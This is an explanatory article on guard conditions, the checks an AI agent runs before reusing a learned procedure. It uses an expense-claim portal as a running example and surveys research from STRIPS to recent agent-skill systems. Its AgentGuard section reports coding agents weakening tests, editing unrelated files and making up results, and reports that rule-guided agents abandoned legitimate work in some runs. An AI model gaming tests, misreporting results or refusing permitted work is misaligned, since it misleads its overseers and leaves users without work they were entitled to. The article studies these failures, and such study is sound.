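# Guard Conditions: Checks That Predict When an Agent's Learned Procedure Will Fail

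## What is a guard condition, and what does it guard?

A guard condition, or guard, is a test that an AI agent performs before it reuses a procedure learned from earlier runs. The result determines whether the procedure, or its next step, may run. A good guard predicts whether the procedure would fail in the current situation and blocks it only if it would. The idea is much older than language models. Researchers in computer science, robot planning and reinforcement learning all developed versions of it, and much of what they found applies to today's agents, which fill in web forms and operate software for people.

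Such an agent is a large language model running in a loop. It receives a task and an observation, such as the text of a web page, and picks an action, such as clicking a button. It then receives a new observation and picks again, until it reaches the goal or its step limit. The record of one run's observations, actions and outcome is a *trace*. By default, the agent doesn't use the trace in its next run. As Chalef, Evans and colleagues note in *Learning by Doing* (2026), a paper on a commercial service from the company Zep, each run starts from the same weights and prompt, so the agent has to solve the same problem again and can repeat its errors. A *learned procedure* is one remedy. The agent, or a second model that reads its traces, writes down the steps that worked as code, text or both, leaving blanks for details that vary. Researchers also call this a "skill" or "workflow".

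### A claim on the expenses portal

Suppose an agent has filed a number of expense claims on a company's web portal and has stored this procedure:

1. Open the claim form.
2. Enter the amount.
3. Attach the receipt.
4. Submit.

The amount and the receipt file are the blanks. The procedure worked in every run the agent learned it from. One day, the agent clicks "submit" while a large receipt is still uploading. The portal accepts the claim without the receipt and displays its usual confirmation. This is a *silent failure*, in which an action has the wrong effect but raises no error.

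The *precondition* of step 4 is everything that must be true for the click to produce a proper claim: the form holds the right amount, the portal has received the whole file, the login session is still alive, and the accounting period is open. Only some of this is visible on the page. A *guard* is a test that the agent can make as a stand-in for the precondition. For step 4, it might be "the receipt's file name is in the list of attachments, and the submit button is enabled", which joins two *predicates*, statements about the current state that are either true or false. A guard can also be checked before the whole procedure starts, such as "the page displays the user's name rather than a login form".

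A *postcondition check* comes after a step and tests whether the step had its intended effect. The check "The page displays a claim number" would have passed in the case of the half-uploaded receipt. "The submitted claim lists one attachment" would have caught the mistake, but only after the accounts department had the faulty claim. Checking afterwards is good enough for a step like opening a form, but a test beforehand is more useful when a step is hard to undo.

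When a guard blocks the procedure, the agent needs a *fallback*. Otherwise the guard prevents a failed claim, but no claim gets filed. The agent can repair the state (wait for the upload, log in again), use another method such as emailing the receipt, drop the procedure and reason from scratch, or ask a person.

### The ideal guard, and how a real one misses it

In 1969 Tony Hoare proposed a logic for proving programs correct, built around a statement that links a precondition to a piece of code. Computer scientists call it the Hoare triple and now write it {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. On the portal, C is the four steps and Q is "the portal holds one claim with the right amount and the right receipt". P is any set of conditions strong enough to make the triple true, and there are many such sets. Edsger Dijkstra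 later singled out the least demanding one, the *weakest precondition*. It is true in exactly those states from which C is certain to finish and to leave Q true. (Hoare's triple makes no promise about finishing. An upload that hangs forever would not violate it.)

For example, if the command subtracts 5 from x and the goal is x > 10, the weakest precondition is x > 15, found by substituting x − 5 for x in the goal. The condition x > 20 also guarantees the goal, but it excludes values that would work, such as 17. The condition x > 12 allows 13, which fails because the command reduces it to 8.

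A guard that tested the weakest precondition would make no mistakes. A stricter guard refuses some runs that would have succeeded, a looser one admits some that fail, and a guard that tests the wrong thing altogether can do both. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | The procedure would succeed | The procedure would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard lets it run** | Correct pass: the claim goes in | Missed failure: the claim goes in without its receipt |
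| **Guard refuses** | False alarm: the agent holds back a claim that was ready | Correct refusal: the agent waits for the upload |

The bottom row is hard to measure because, after a refusal, nobody sees what the procedure would have done. A false alarm and a correct refusal leave the same record unless someone runs the procedure anyway.

Dijkstra's method works backwards from the goal through the text of the program. The agent cannot do this on the portal because it has never seen the portal's code. It has to infer from traces what the successful runs had in common and what the failed ones lacked. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots whose skills are black boxes. The system tries a skill from many starting situations and describes each situation with a set of predicates. It then groups the successful runs by their effect and takes the predicates shared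 by all the starting situations in a group as the precondition. If a successful start and a failed start both satisfy the current precondition, the vocabulary must be missing a predicate that tells them apart, so the system prompts a vision-language model with images from both runs to propose one.

On the portal, the same recipe would lead to two kinds of error. If every successful claim happened to be in euros and the vocabulary has a predicate for currency, the guard will include "the currency is euros" and raise a false alarm on a dollar claim. If no recorded run took place after the close of an accounting period, the guard will include no predicate about the period and will miss the failure on the first late claim.

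More runs help, and Yang and colleagues put a bound on how much. With n independent samples, their learned model misses less than a fraction ε of the feasible transitions with probability at least 1 − |H|·exp(−nε), where |H| is the number of candidate models. With a million candidates, it takes about 340 samples, a large number of expense claims, to bring the chance of missing 5% or more of the feasible transitions below 5%. The bound assumes that later claims come from the same unchanged portal, and it covers only false alarms. For missed failures, the paper's soundness theorem guarantees only that at least one observed transition supports each learned rule.

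Two further obstacles would remain even with unlimited traces. Nobody can write down every precondition of a real-world action, and when a step has several possible outcomes, Dijkstra's definition requires the goal to hold in all of them. If a portal times out once in two hundred clicks, no state guarantees success, so a perfect logical guard would reject every claim. A useful guard therefore has to accept states in which the procedure will probably work.

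### Permission and resemblance are different questions

The finance department might forbid the agent to submit claims above 500 euros without a manager's approval. Like a guard, this rule is checked just before the action and can block it, but it doesn't predict whether the action will fail. The portal may well accept a 900-euro claim that the rule forbids. Successful runs are therefore no evidence against the rule, whereas a successful run from a state that a guard would have refused is direct evidence against that guard. The fallbacks differ too, because the agent may look for another way to do the task when a guard predicts failure, but it should not look for a way around a prohibition.

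Retrieval is the search through stored procedures for one that fits the task. The request "claim my taxi fare" will retrieve the expenses procedure even when the portal is down for maintenance, because the search compares descriptions. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *GraSP* that this matching often selects skills that are on topic but wrong for the current state. Their system, built at Tencent, separates retrieval from checking preconditions. It first retrieves a few skills and arranges them in a graph, with an edge wherever the effect of one skill satisfies a precondition of another. At run time it tests each skill's preconditions, runs the skill, and then verifies the effect. If a precondition is false, it can insert steps that make it true. It can also skip a skill when the current state already provides everything that later skills need from it. When confidence in the retrieved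 skills is low, or when repairs fail, the agent can go back to ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting without stored skills.

### Triangle tables, remembered failures and initiation sets

A robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute already had most of that design in 1972. Its planner, STRIPS, described every action by a precondition, a list of facts that the action makes true, and a list of facts that it deletes. For example, to go through door d from room r1 to room r2, the robot must be in r1 and d must connect the two rooms. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) added a way to save a finished plan for later use. The system replaced specific rooms and boxes with parameters, but only as far as the plan's logic allowed. It determined this limit by redoing the proof of each step's precondition with the parameters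 in place and keeping whatever constraints the proof imposed.

They stored the result in a *triangle table*. Each step has a row that lists the facts that hold just before the step runs and marks the ones its precondition needs. The leftmost column holds marked facts that must be true before the plan starts, and each other column holds facts that one earlier step supplies. For any step i, the table contains a block of cells called the i-th *kernel*. If all the marked facts in that kernel are true, the plan can run from step i to the end. The kernel leaves out facts that the remaining steps will produce.

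A companion program, PLANEX, used the kernels as guards. Before every action, it checked whether the goal was already true and, if so, stopped. Otherwise it checked the kernels from the last step backwards and carried out the first step it found whose kernel was true. If no kernel was true, it called the planner again. In the expenses portal, this rule would handle a half-finished draft fairly well. If the form is open with the right amount and the receipt attached, the kernel for step 4 is true and the agent goes straight to "submit". If the portal has lost the attachment, that kernel is false but the kernel for step 3 is true, so the agent attaches the file again.

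Fikes and colleagues took the preconditions from action descriptions that people had written in advance, so a kernel is a sufficient condition only as far as those descriptions are correct. Chen, in a blog post also titled *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference that reuses two of their logical operations to learn planning policies. One replaces constants with parameters. The other is regression, which works backwards from a goal to what must hold before it, much as Dijkstra's calculation does.

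Learning guard conditions from failure began with CHEF, a program that created Szechwan recipes by adapting old ones. CHEF stored successful plans under the goals they satisfied and the problems they avoided, and it stored failures under the features of the situation that predicted them (Hammond, 1986, *CHEF*). If those features appeared again, CHEF could predict the problem before it began planning. A companion paper, *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (Hammond, 1986), explains that CHEF found these features by analyzing what had caused each failure. It contrasts this "anticipate and avoid" approach with the "create and debug" approach of earlier planners. An expense agent that worked like CHEF would store the lost receipt under "large file, upload in progress", a guard condition learned from one trace.

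In reinforcement learning, *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an *option*, a course of action that lasts several time steps, by three components: a policy that picks the actions, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an *initiation set* of states in which the option is available. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option ends when the door is open, and the initiation set contains the states in which a door is present.

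An initiation set in this sense marks where it makes sense to start, and one of its uses is to limit the states where the policy must be defined. The definition does not require that starting there will work, so the set for opening a door can include states where the door is locked. Yang and colleagues use the term more strictly, for the states from which a skill can be executed successfully, and a guard tries to capture that stricter set.

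### Where a precondition goes in a 2026 skill file

The common format for packaging procedures is now Agent Skills, which Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both load. Anthropic published it as an open standard in December 2025 and, according to Chalef and colleagues, donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference documents. Agent Skills' *Specification* allows six fields in the file's header (name, description, license, compatibility, metadata and allowed tools), none of which is for preconditions.

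Three of the fields come close to holding a guard. The description states what the skill does and when to use it, and agents see it at startup, so it helps them find the right skill. Compatibility covers standing requirements such as installed programs or network access, not temporary states such as "the receipt has finished uploading". The allowed-tools field only lists tools that the skill has advance approval to use. An author could put conditions under metadata, but the format doesn't require agents to act on them. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, singled out the metadata field when he called the specification "quite heavily under-specified". Guards therefore end up in the body of the file, which has no prescribed structure, or in a script.

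Many skill authors don't even say when to use the skill. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran 31 automated checks on 138,133 public SKILL.md files. Nearly all the files had a description, but 52.3% gave no guidance on what should trigger the skill. None of the checks was for preconditions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) does advise authors to state the cases in which a skill does not apply and to list readiness checks for the environment.

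Research systems tend to record preconditions separately from the procedure itself. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) turns traces into Python functions, each with a contract that has entries for preconditions and postconditions. *Skill-V* (2026) puts the conditions in an executable rubric attached to the skill, though a new skill may guide the agent while its rubric is still empty. *SkillZip* (2026) has a model extract the conditions from ordinary skill text, with the instruction that a precondition "must block execution when false". This instruction helps separate preconditions from the advice that fills skill files and should not stop a run.

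Chalef and colleagues keep a structured contract in their database, with separate fields for preconditions and for situations in which the skill should not run. But agents receive a SKILL.md file that the service generates from the contract, where the precondition is a line of prose. For the expenses skill, it might read "wait until the receipt has uploaded". The check happens only if the model reads that line and acts on it.

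## How are past failures turned into conditions?

An agent learns a guard by comparing the runs in which a procedure failed with the runs in which it worked. It looks for something that was visible beforehand and sets the failures apart. Systems differ in which parts of this they automate and which they skip, but a full pipeline has six steps:

1. Collect traces of failed and successful runs, each labeled with its outcome.
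2. Find the step at which each failed run went wrong.
3. Propose a predicate that was visible before that step and might account for the failure.
4. Count how often the same predicate held in successful runs.
5. Generalize the predicate so that it covers more than the page it came from.
6. Attach it to the step as a guard, together with a fallback.

Suppose the expenses portal starts showing a cookie banner that sometimes covers the lower half of the claim form. The agent's click on "attach" lands on the banner, no file uploads, and the portal accepts a claim without a receipt. The agent traces the bad claims to that click and notices that the banner was already on the page. It then checks its successful runs, finds that hardly any of them had the banner, and adds a guard to step 3 of the procedure: "no banner covers the form". The fallback is to close the banner and check again.

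The hard parts are proposing, testing and generalizing the predicate, and researchers have tried three methods. A language model can read the failures and write the check. A system can learn rules from a model's wrong predictions about whether each action will succeed. Or a program can score a large pool of candidate predicates by counting runs. Counting is the oldest method and the easiest to examine, and it exposes errors that can go unnoticed in the other two.

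### Which runs failed, and where?

All of this depends on knowing which runs failed, and a silent failure doesn't show in the trace. On the portal, the agent might learn about a missing receipt only when the accounts department returns the claim a week later. Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005) faced the same problem in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, where one of the bugs they studied in C programs produced wrong output without crashing. They ran a correct version of the program alongside the faulty one and labeled a run as failed if the outputs differed. An agent seldom has a correct version of itself to compare with, so it needs a known right answer, a reliable postcondition check or a person to judge the result.

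An error often appears at a later step than the one that caused it. Liblit and colleagues investigated a crash in EXIF, an open-source program for image data, that happened while the program was saving a file. The best predictor was a condition in the loading code, which had run much earlier. When a record extended past the end of a buffer, the loader returned early and left a pointer unset, and the saving code later tried to use that pointer. Across all their experiments, the list of active function calls at the moment of the crash helped with about half the bugs and was nearly useless for the rest. Similarly, the agent on the portal may discover the loss after "submit", but the guard has to come before "attach".

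### Forty claims and three suspects

In Liblit and colleagues' method, the program records whether each run failed and which predicates from a long list were true at some point during the run. Typical predicates are "this function returned a negative number" and "this variable is larger than that one". An agent can produce the same kind of record by checking a list of predicates against the page before each step.

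The score for a predicate P starts from two failure rates. F(P) is the number of failed runs in which P was true, and S(P) is the number of successful runs in which P was true.

- Failure(P) = F(P) / (F(P) + S(P)), the failure rate among runs in which P was true.
- Context(P) is the failure rate among all runs that reached the point where the program checks P, whether P was true or false.
- Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P).

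Suppose the agent has filed 40 claims, 12 of which failed, and it checked three predicates before the "attach" step in every run. All three predicates then have the same context, 12/40 or 0.30.

| Predicate | Runs in which it held | Of those, failed | Failure rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banner covers the form | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| The receipt is a PDF | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| It is January | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

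A guard that refuses whenever the banner covers the form would have caught 8 of the 12 failures and blocked 1 of the 28 successes. The other four failures must have another cause. The PDF predicate does not help predict failure, because claims with a PDF fail exactly as often as claims in general.

The link between January and failure could easily be due to chance. If the month had no effect, three runs drawn at random from these forty would include at least two failures about 21% of the time. If the banner had no effect, nine runs drawn the same way would include at least eight failures about once in 19,000 draws.

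Liblit and colleagues keep a predicate only if the 95% confidence interval for its increase lies entirely above zero. They also show that the increase is positive exactly when the predicate is more common among failed runs than among successful ones, so comparing those two shares is a quick check by hand. The banner was present in 67% of failures and 4% of successes, a difference with a rough 95% interval of 36 to 91 percentage points. For January, the shares are 17% and 4%, and the interval runs from −9 to 35 points. Because that interval includes zero, they would drop January.

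A useless predicate has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing the filter, so about 25 out of 1,000 useless predicates would pass. An agent that tries many candidates on the same forty runs should therefore test the one it chooses on new runs before relying on it.

### One predicate per cause

The four failures without a banner need a second guard. Liblit and colleagues look for further guards the way a programmer fixes the worst bug and then checks what still breaks. Their algorithm ranks the surviving predicates, picks the top one, discards every run in which that predicate was true, and repeats with the remaining runs.

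On the portal, picking the banner removes nine runs and leaves 31, of which four failed. If both failed January claims also had a banner, the only January run left is a success, so January is automatically eliminated as a predicate. A predicate that explains the other four failures, perhaps an expired login, may now be easier to spot.

A predicate that covers many failures is often true in many successes too, and one that is always followed by failure often covers very few cases. To balance the two, Liblit's team ranks predicates by the harmonic mean of the increase and a coverage term, log F(P) / log(total failures). The mean is high only if both are high. The banner predicate scores 0.69 and the January predicate scores 0.32.

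The team ran the algorithm on five programs, with about 32,000 runs for most of them. For Rhythmbox, a music player, the significance filter cut 857,384 predicates to 537, and the elimination loop cut those to 15. In a test on MOSS, a plagiarism detector, the researchers planted nine bugs. Seven of them caused failures in the recorded runs, and the top eight predicates covered all seven.

The number of failures matters more than the total number of runs. Each bug took between 10 and 40 failing runs to isolate. If a cause produces failures in a fraction p of all runs, collecting F failures takes about F/p runs. The banner accounts for 8 failures in 40 runs, so p is 0.2, and by that standard the agent would need between 50 and 200 claims. Forty is somewhat low, although an agent with a short list of plausible predicates has fewer to rule out than a debugger with hundreds of thousands.

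### Why failures alone are not enough

The same table shows how studying only failures can mislead the agent. Of the 12 failed claims, 9 had a PDF receipt and 8 had a banner, so anyone who read just those traces would have slightly more reason to suspect PDFs than banners. But 21 of the 28 successful claims also had a PDF receipt, the same 75% rate as the failed claims, so PDFs don't help predict failure in this table.

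Even with both kinds of run, a correlation can mislead. Liblit's team gives the example of a program that tests whether a pointer is empty and, if so, sets x to 0 and then crashes. On that branch, "x equals 0" has a failure rate of 1.0, but so does every other predicate that is true there, because the program is already certain to crash. The context score corrects for this because all runs that reach the line fail anyway, so the increase is zero. On the portal, the agent may open the "problems with attachments" help page only after an upload has failed. Anything it sees on that page would look like a perfect predictor of failure if the agent compared it with all forty runs instead of only those that reached the page.

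Some predicates are linked to several causes of failure at once. In Unix programs, a long command line predicts crashes because it exercises more unusual code, but it is useless for finding any particular bug. "The claim has many lines" could be a similar predicate on the portal, and a guard built on it would refuse long claims, most of which might be fine. Other predicates describe only part of the real cause. For example, "the banner text mentions partner sites" misses failures from every other version of the banner.

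The trickiest case for an agent is a predicate that predicts failure without causing it. Suppose the portal displays the banner only after a nightly update, and the update itself breaks the upload. Refusing to run while the banner is up would still prevent failures, but the guard's fallback of closing the banner would not, because the agent would continue with a broken upload. Predicting failure is therefore enough for a guard that only refuses to run, but a guard that repairs the state requires knowledge of the cause, or at least a record of runs in which the agent made the repair and then succeeded.

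### The rule of three

A clean record among successes is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the agent finds a predicate that was true in none of the 28 successful claims. Its observed false alarm rate is zero, but the true rate, r, may not be. The chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent successes is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

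(1 − r)^n = 0.05,

which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 28 successes, the guard might still refuse about one good run in nine. To bring the limit down to 1%, the agent would need 300 successes without a false alarm. The banner predicate, with its one false alarm in 28, has an observed rate of 3.6%, but the same reasoning puts the upper limit near 16%.

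Even these limits are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the successes are independent and that the agent chose the predicate before looking at them. Twenty-eight claims that one employee filed in one week on the same template are not 28 independent tests. If the agent picked the predicate from a long list because it had no false alarms, some of that clean record is luck.

### Searching for a formula

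Sometimes no single predicate separates the failures from the successes, but a combination does. A banner might matter only if the receipt is not yet attached. Precondition inference looks for such combinations by running a piece of code on many inputs and searching for a logical formula that is true for the inputs that work and false for those that fail.

Earlier methods needed a person to supply the predicates. *Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features* (Padhi, Sharma and Millstein, 2016) introduces PIE, a tool that generates new ones. Like Yang and colleagues' robot system, PIE searches for a new predicate whenever the existing ones cannot separate a success from a failure.

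A formula that fits all the tests can still be wrong. Menguy, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *A Query-Based Constraint Acquisition Approach for Enhanced Precision in Program Precondition Inference*, show this with a small C function that looks through a list a, of length m, for the first item that also occurs in a list b, of length n. It crashes if it tries to read a list that does not exist. The correct precondition is

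(m > 0 ⇒ a exists) and (m > 0 and n > 0 ⇒ b exists).

With 100 random tests, PIE returned a formula that accepts every input with m ≤ 1, including m = 1 with no list a, which crashes. With 1,000 tests, it got that case right but still accepted a missing list b when n = 1. With 10,000 tests, it found the correct condition. Both mistakes occur where a length is exactly one, a boundary that random inputs seldom hit. Used as guards, both incorrect formulas would have classified every test correctly but missed failures on later inputs.

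Menguy's team gets the correct answer from 45 tests because their tool, PreCA, chooses each test. PreCA keeps a set of candidate conditions that fit every result so far. It then builds an input on which some of these candidates disagree, runs the function, and removes the candidates that the result contradicts. If the tool's language can express the correct condition and every run finishes, PreCA is guaranteed to end with the weakest precondition.

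An agent could copy the idea by opening a claim form and leaving the banner in place, or by closing the banner on a day when uploads tend to fail. These experiments would also show what causes the failures, which counting does not show. However, the agent would need a test copy of the portal, because otherwise each experiment would file a real claim. PreCA also assumes that the function always gives the same result for the same input, which isn't true of a portal that occasionally times out.

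Giving the search a richer vocabulary can make it worse. Padhi (2020), in *Data-Driven Learning of Invariants and Specifications*, found that program synthesis tools failed on some problems when given an expressive language but solved them with a simpler one. He treats this as overfitting. With forty claims and thousands of possible formulas, some formula will match all forty by chance.

### A language model reads the failures

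Counting only works on predicates that somebody has already thought of. A language model can read a trace and propose a predicate that is on no list, such as "a banner covers the form". *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HASP that uses this ability. Its main test case is an agent that searches the web, reads documents and then answers a question. HASP checks the agent's next proposed action rather than a stored sequence of steps, but it derives its checks from recorded failures, as a guard must.

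HASP starts from questions the agent answered wrongly. Twelve hand-written detectors check for known problems, such as giving a final answer before reading any document. In parallel, a "teacher" model reads each failed trace next to the correct answer. It returns a category, a one-sentence description of the failure, the moment when it shows, and a hint for preventing it. The system merges near-duplicates and drops any group with fewer than three failures.

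For each of the larger groups, the agent's own model then writes a short Python class with two functions. The first, should_activate(), checks the current state and the proposed action and returns true or false. The second, intervene(), supplies the fallback by either changing the action or adding a note to what the agent reads next. For example, one skill in the library activates when a search query is longer than 15 words and replaces it with a shorter one. For newly written skills, the prompt forbids calls to a language model inside should_activate(), so the condition has to be plain code.

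A new skill must pass two checks. The system first runs it on nine made-up combinations of state and action to see whether it works at all. The teacher model then scores it on five criteria, one of which is whether the trigger is too broad or too narrow. Neither check replays the skill on recorded successes to count how often it would have fired, so the only estimate of the false alarm rate is the teacher's opinion. The trigger received the lowest average score of the five, 0.75 out of 1.

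Even so, the results are good. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of 200 questions that each require several searches, Liu and colleagues report these average accuracies:

| Agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loop of reasoning and acting | 31.2% |
| Skills as text in the prompt | 20.5% |
| Skills as code that can change the action | 51.0% |
| Skills as code, with a teacher model choosing among them | 56.2% |

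The gains were much smaller in mathematics and programming. The code skills raised the mathematics average from 34.2% to 35.9%, and they reached 63.4% in programming, compared with 61.2% for skills in the prompt. On the web, HASP's fallbacks mostly send the agent back to search again when it is about to answer too early, and a wrong answer to a math problem can't be fixed as easily.

The filtering experiment matters more for guards in general. Liu's team also trained the model on corrected runs while the library kept growing. With both gates, accuracy on the web questions was 60.3%, compared with 59.3% for a fixed library, so the new skills added only one point. Accuracy fell to 36.3% without the gates and was below 49% with either gate alone. However, an appendix describes the 60.3% setup as a lighter mode that only checks whether new code parses and is not a duplicate, with no teacher review.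 This makes it somewhat unclear which filter produced the gain, but accuracy clearly suffered when nothing was filtered.

### Fifteen rules from 461 bad runs

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It starts with 642 documented failures on 382 tasks. Each task was ordinary repository work with one step inserted to provoke bad behavior, such as an unsafe request, a command that does not exist, or an ambiguous instruction. In the failed runs, agents edited unrelated files, weakened tests or made up results.

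Before learning anything, they split the data by task. The 461 traces from 282 tasks were available for writing rules, and 100 other tasks were reserved for the evaluation. Human reviewers had already marked one abnormal action in each trace. AgentGuard turns each marked action into a rule with five fields:

- When: the task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- DoNot: change the test so that it passes.
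- Unless: the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- Instead: fix the code and run the test again.
- ApplyAt: while modifying the project and while validating it.

In each rule, "When" and "Unless" together form the condition, and "Instead" is the fallback. AgentGuard then merges rules that restrict the same action in the same circumstances and recommend the same response. It merges a narrow rule into a broad one only if the broad rule doesn't restrict any additional legitimate work. This reduced 461 findings to 15 rules.

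Dai and Wang ran Claude Code, with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, three times on each of the 100 reserved tasks, with and without the rules.

| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Inserted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
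| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal actions fell sharply across many tasks when the agent had the rules. Abnormal behavior appeared only without the rules on 41 tasks, only with them on 3, and in both conditions on another 33. It may have persisted on those 33 partly because the rules are only text in the model's context, so nothing stops the agent from ignoring them.

The rules also made the agent refuse or abandon legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs, which it had never done without them. This is unsurprising, because all 461 traces used to construct the rules were failures. Dai and Wang could require that a rule not interfere with legitimate work, but they had no successful runs on which to measure whether it did. As in the PDF example, a condition present in every failure may be just as common in successful runs.

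The size of the benefit is uncertain because the reviewers could see from the traces which runs had used the rules, and because the experiment compared using the rules only with using no rules. It therefore doesn't show whether the 461 traces taught the agent anything that a careful programmer could not have written down in an afternoon. Some of the rules are also closer to prohibitions than to predictions of failure. For example, a rule against rewriting a test to make it pass doesn't predict failure, since the rewritten test will usually pass.

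### Rules from wrong predictions

*WALL-E 2.0* uses successes as well as failures, and it concentrates on cases the model does not already understand. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it mainly in Mars, a game similar to Minecraft that changes the usual rules of the world so that a language model's common sense misleads it. Before each action, a language model predicts whether the action will succeed. After the action, the system saves the prediction if it was wrong.

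A language model reads the recent actions and outcomes and proposes rules for when an action will fail. For example, "make" fails if no table is nearby. The prompt specifies that the rules must fit all the recorded outcomes and not mention any specific item or tool. The model then translates each rule into a Python function that returns a verdict, an explanation and a suggestion. If a rule's verdict on an action differs from the model's, the agent follows the rule and uses the suggestion to plan again.

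To keep the set small, Zhou and colleagues choose the rules that together correct the most wrong predictions. If D(r) is the set of wrong predictions that rule r corrects, the system tries to find a set R of at most l rules that makes the union of the D(r) as large as possible. It does this greedily, at each step adding the rule that corrects the most predictions not yet covered. Suppose the portal agent has made ten wrong predictions. Rule A corrects six of them, rule B corrects five, four of which A also corrects, and rule C corrects three that neither A nor B covers. The system takes A first, then C, which adds three, and then B, which adds one. With a limit of two rules, the system leaves out B, even though B corrects more predictions than C.

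Pruning the learned rules raised the agent's average reward in Mars from 1.5 to 6.7, with six rules left in the set. The agent averaged 3.6 with no learned rules, so it did much worse with the unpruned set than with none. A single rule raised the average to 4.3. An agent that stored successful plans as examples improved only from 3.6 to 4.5. The scores are averages over nine trials of a noisy game, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 1.5 and 6.7 is hard to attribute to noise.

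It also mattered where the rules were placed. Rules that checked the agent's proposed actions gave the full 6.7, while the same kind of knowledge in the agent's prompt gave 5.5. In HASP, code that could change an action also did far better than advice on web questions.

The learned rules eventually corrected 92.3% of the predictions that the model had got wrong. However, both this measure and the pruning count only the wrong predictions that a rule corrects, not the correct predictions that it makes wrong. The rule "submit always fails" would score very well on coverage because it corrects every failure that the model did not predict, but it would also block every good claim. The instruction that a rule must fit all the recorded outcomes, including successes, keeps such rules out, but only if the language model follows it. An agent could easily fix this by subtracting a rule's false alarms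 from its coverage before ranking it.

### Widening the condition and adding a fallback

A predicate taken straight from a trace is usually too specific. For example, "The banner with the text 'We value your privacy' covers the form" will not match the next version of the banner. All three systems that use a language model tell the model to generalize, and WALL-E 2.0 also bans the names of particular objects. AgentGuard removes a file path or an error message from a rule only if the rule would still apply in the same situations.

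Each change of wording creates a new predicate, so the agent has to recount the runs in which it holds. Suppose the agent widens "a banner covers the form" to "anything overlaps the form". The new predicate also matches a harmless chat button that floats over one corner of the form, so it might hold in 14 runs, of which 9 failed. It catches one more failure but blocks 5 successes instead of 1, and its increase drops from 0.59 to 0.34. "Something covers the attach button" might be the better generalization, because it describes what gets in the way of the click.

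The fallback can also come from the trace. In some failed runs, the agent may have recovered later by closing the banner and attaching the receipt again, so the repair is known to work from that state. If no run contains a recovery, the safest fallback is to stop and ask. A repair also needs a limit, because the agent could otherwise keep closing a banner that comes back each time. HASP lets most skills change an action at most twice per question. On the portal, the complete guard for step 3 might read: if something covers the attach button, close it and check again; after two attempts, leave the claim as a draft and tell the employee.

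## Who or what decides whether a condition holds?

The guard for step 3 begins "if something covers the attach button". At run time, a script can check this by querying the page, or a vision model can give a yes-or-no answer from a screenshot. A statistical model built from old traces can instead estimate the chance that the run will fail. Or the agent can read the condition in its instructions and judge for itself.

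| Evaluator | Evidence it uses | Cost of one check | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Page structure, files, the text of a command | Milliseconds | Lacks a fact that matters |
| Vision or language model | Screenshot, page text, the task | One more model call | Misreads a small detail |
| Learned probability | A few predicates, plus counts from old traces | Milliseconds, once the traces exist | Rests on too few traces or a missing predicate |
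| The agent itself | Everything in its context | No extra call | Skips the check |

### Code that checks the action first

For the banner, a script can look up which element is at the center of the attach button. If that element isn't the button, something is covering it. The script always gives the same result for the same page, and anyone can read it to see why the check failed. However, it can't check a condition that isn't represented in the page's structure, such as whether the receipt is legible.

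*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well such checks work for coding agents, which run shell commands and edit files. The checks test whether an action can take effect as written, so they cover only part of a precondition, but many stored procedures consist of just these commands and edits. Althoubi specified the correct result of each action before running any trials. Each trial could then end in a success, a silent failure, or a clean failure, in which the action doesn't take effect and the agent gets an error it can respond to.

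The command test contains 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. One fifth are valid examples from a public collection. The rest are split equally among four kinds of fault: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invented long option (such as `--colour` for a program that doesn't have it), and an invented short option. The verifier uses the shell to parse the command without running it, checks whether the program is installed, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text.

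| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program name only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program name and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Name, syntax and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All checks, with no verdict on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The name and syntax checks raise no false alarms because they test directly for what makes a command invalid. The shell can't run a line it can't parse. The two checks catch half of all errors because Althoubi put half of them in the name and syntax groups. They would be much less useful to an agent that mostly gets options wrong.

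All 198 false alarms came from the option check. In each case the option was real, but the verifier had failed to extract it from the help text. The "currency is euros" guard makes the same kind of error by treating anything missing from its records as wrong.

### Exact checks block, uncertain checks warn

A verifier can also abstain, or give no verdict. When Althoubi's verifier abstains, it lets the command run. It abstains for the 9% of tools whose help text yields no list of options. In the last row of the table, it also abstains on options with one dash and several letters, such as `-rn`, which could be one option or two short ones run together. This lowered the false alarm rate from 10.0% to 7.0%.

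The share of errors caught stayed at 95.8% with this improvement, but abstaining couldn't have lowered it because the test contains no invalid option of that form. If a real agent invented such an option, it would get past the verifier.

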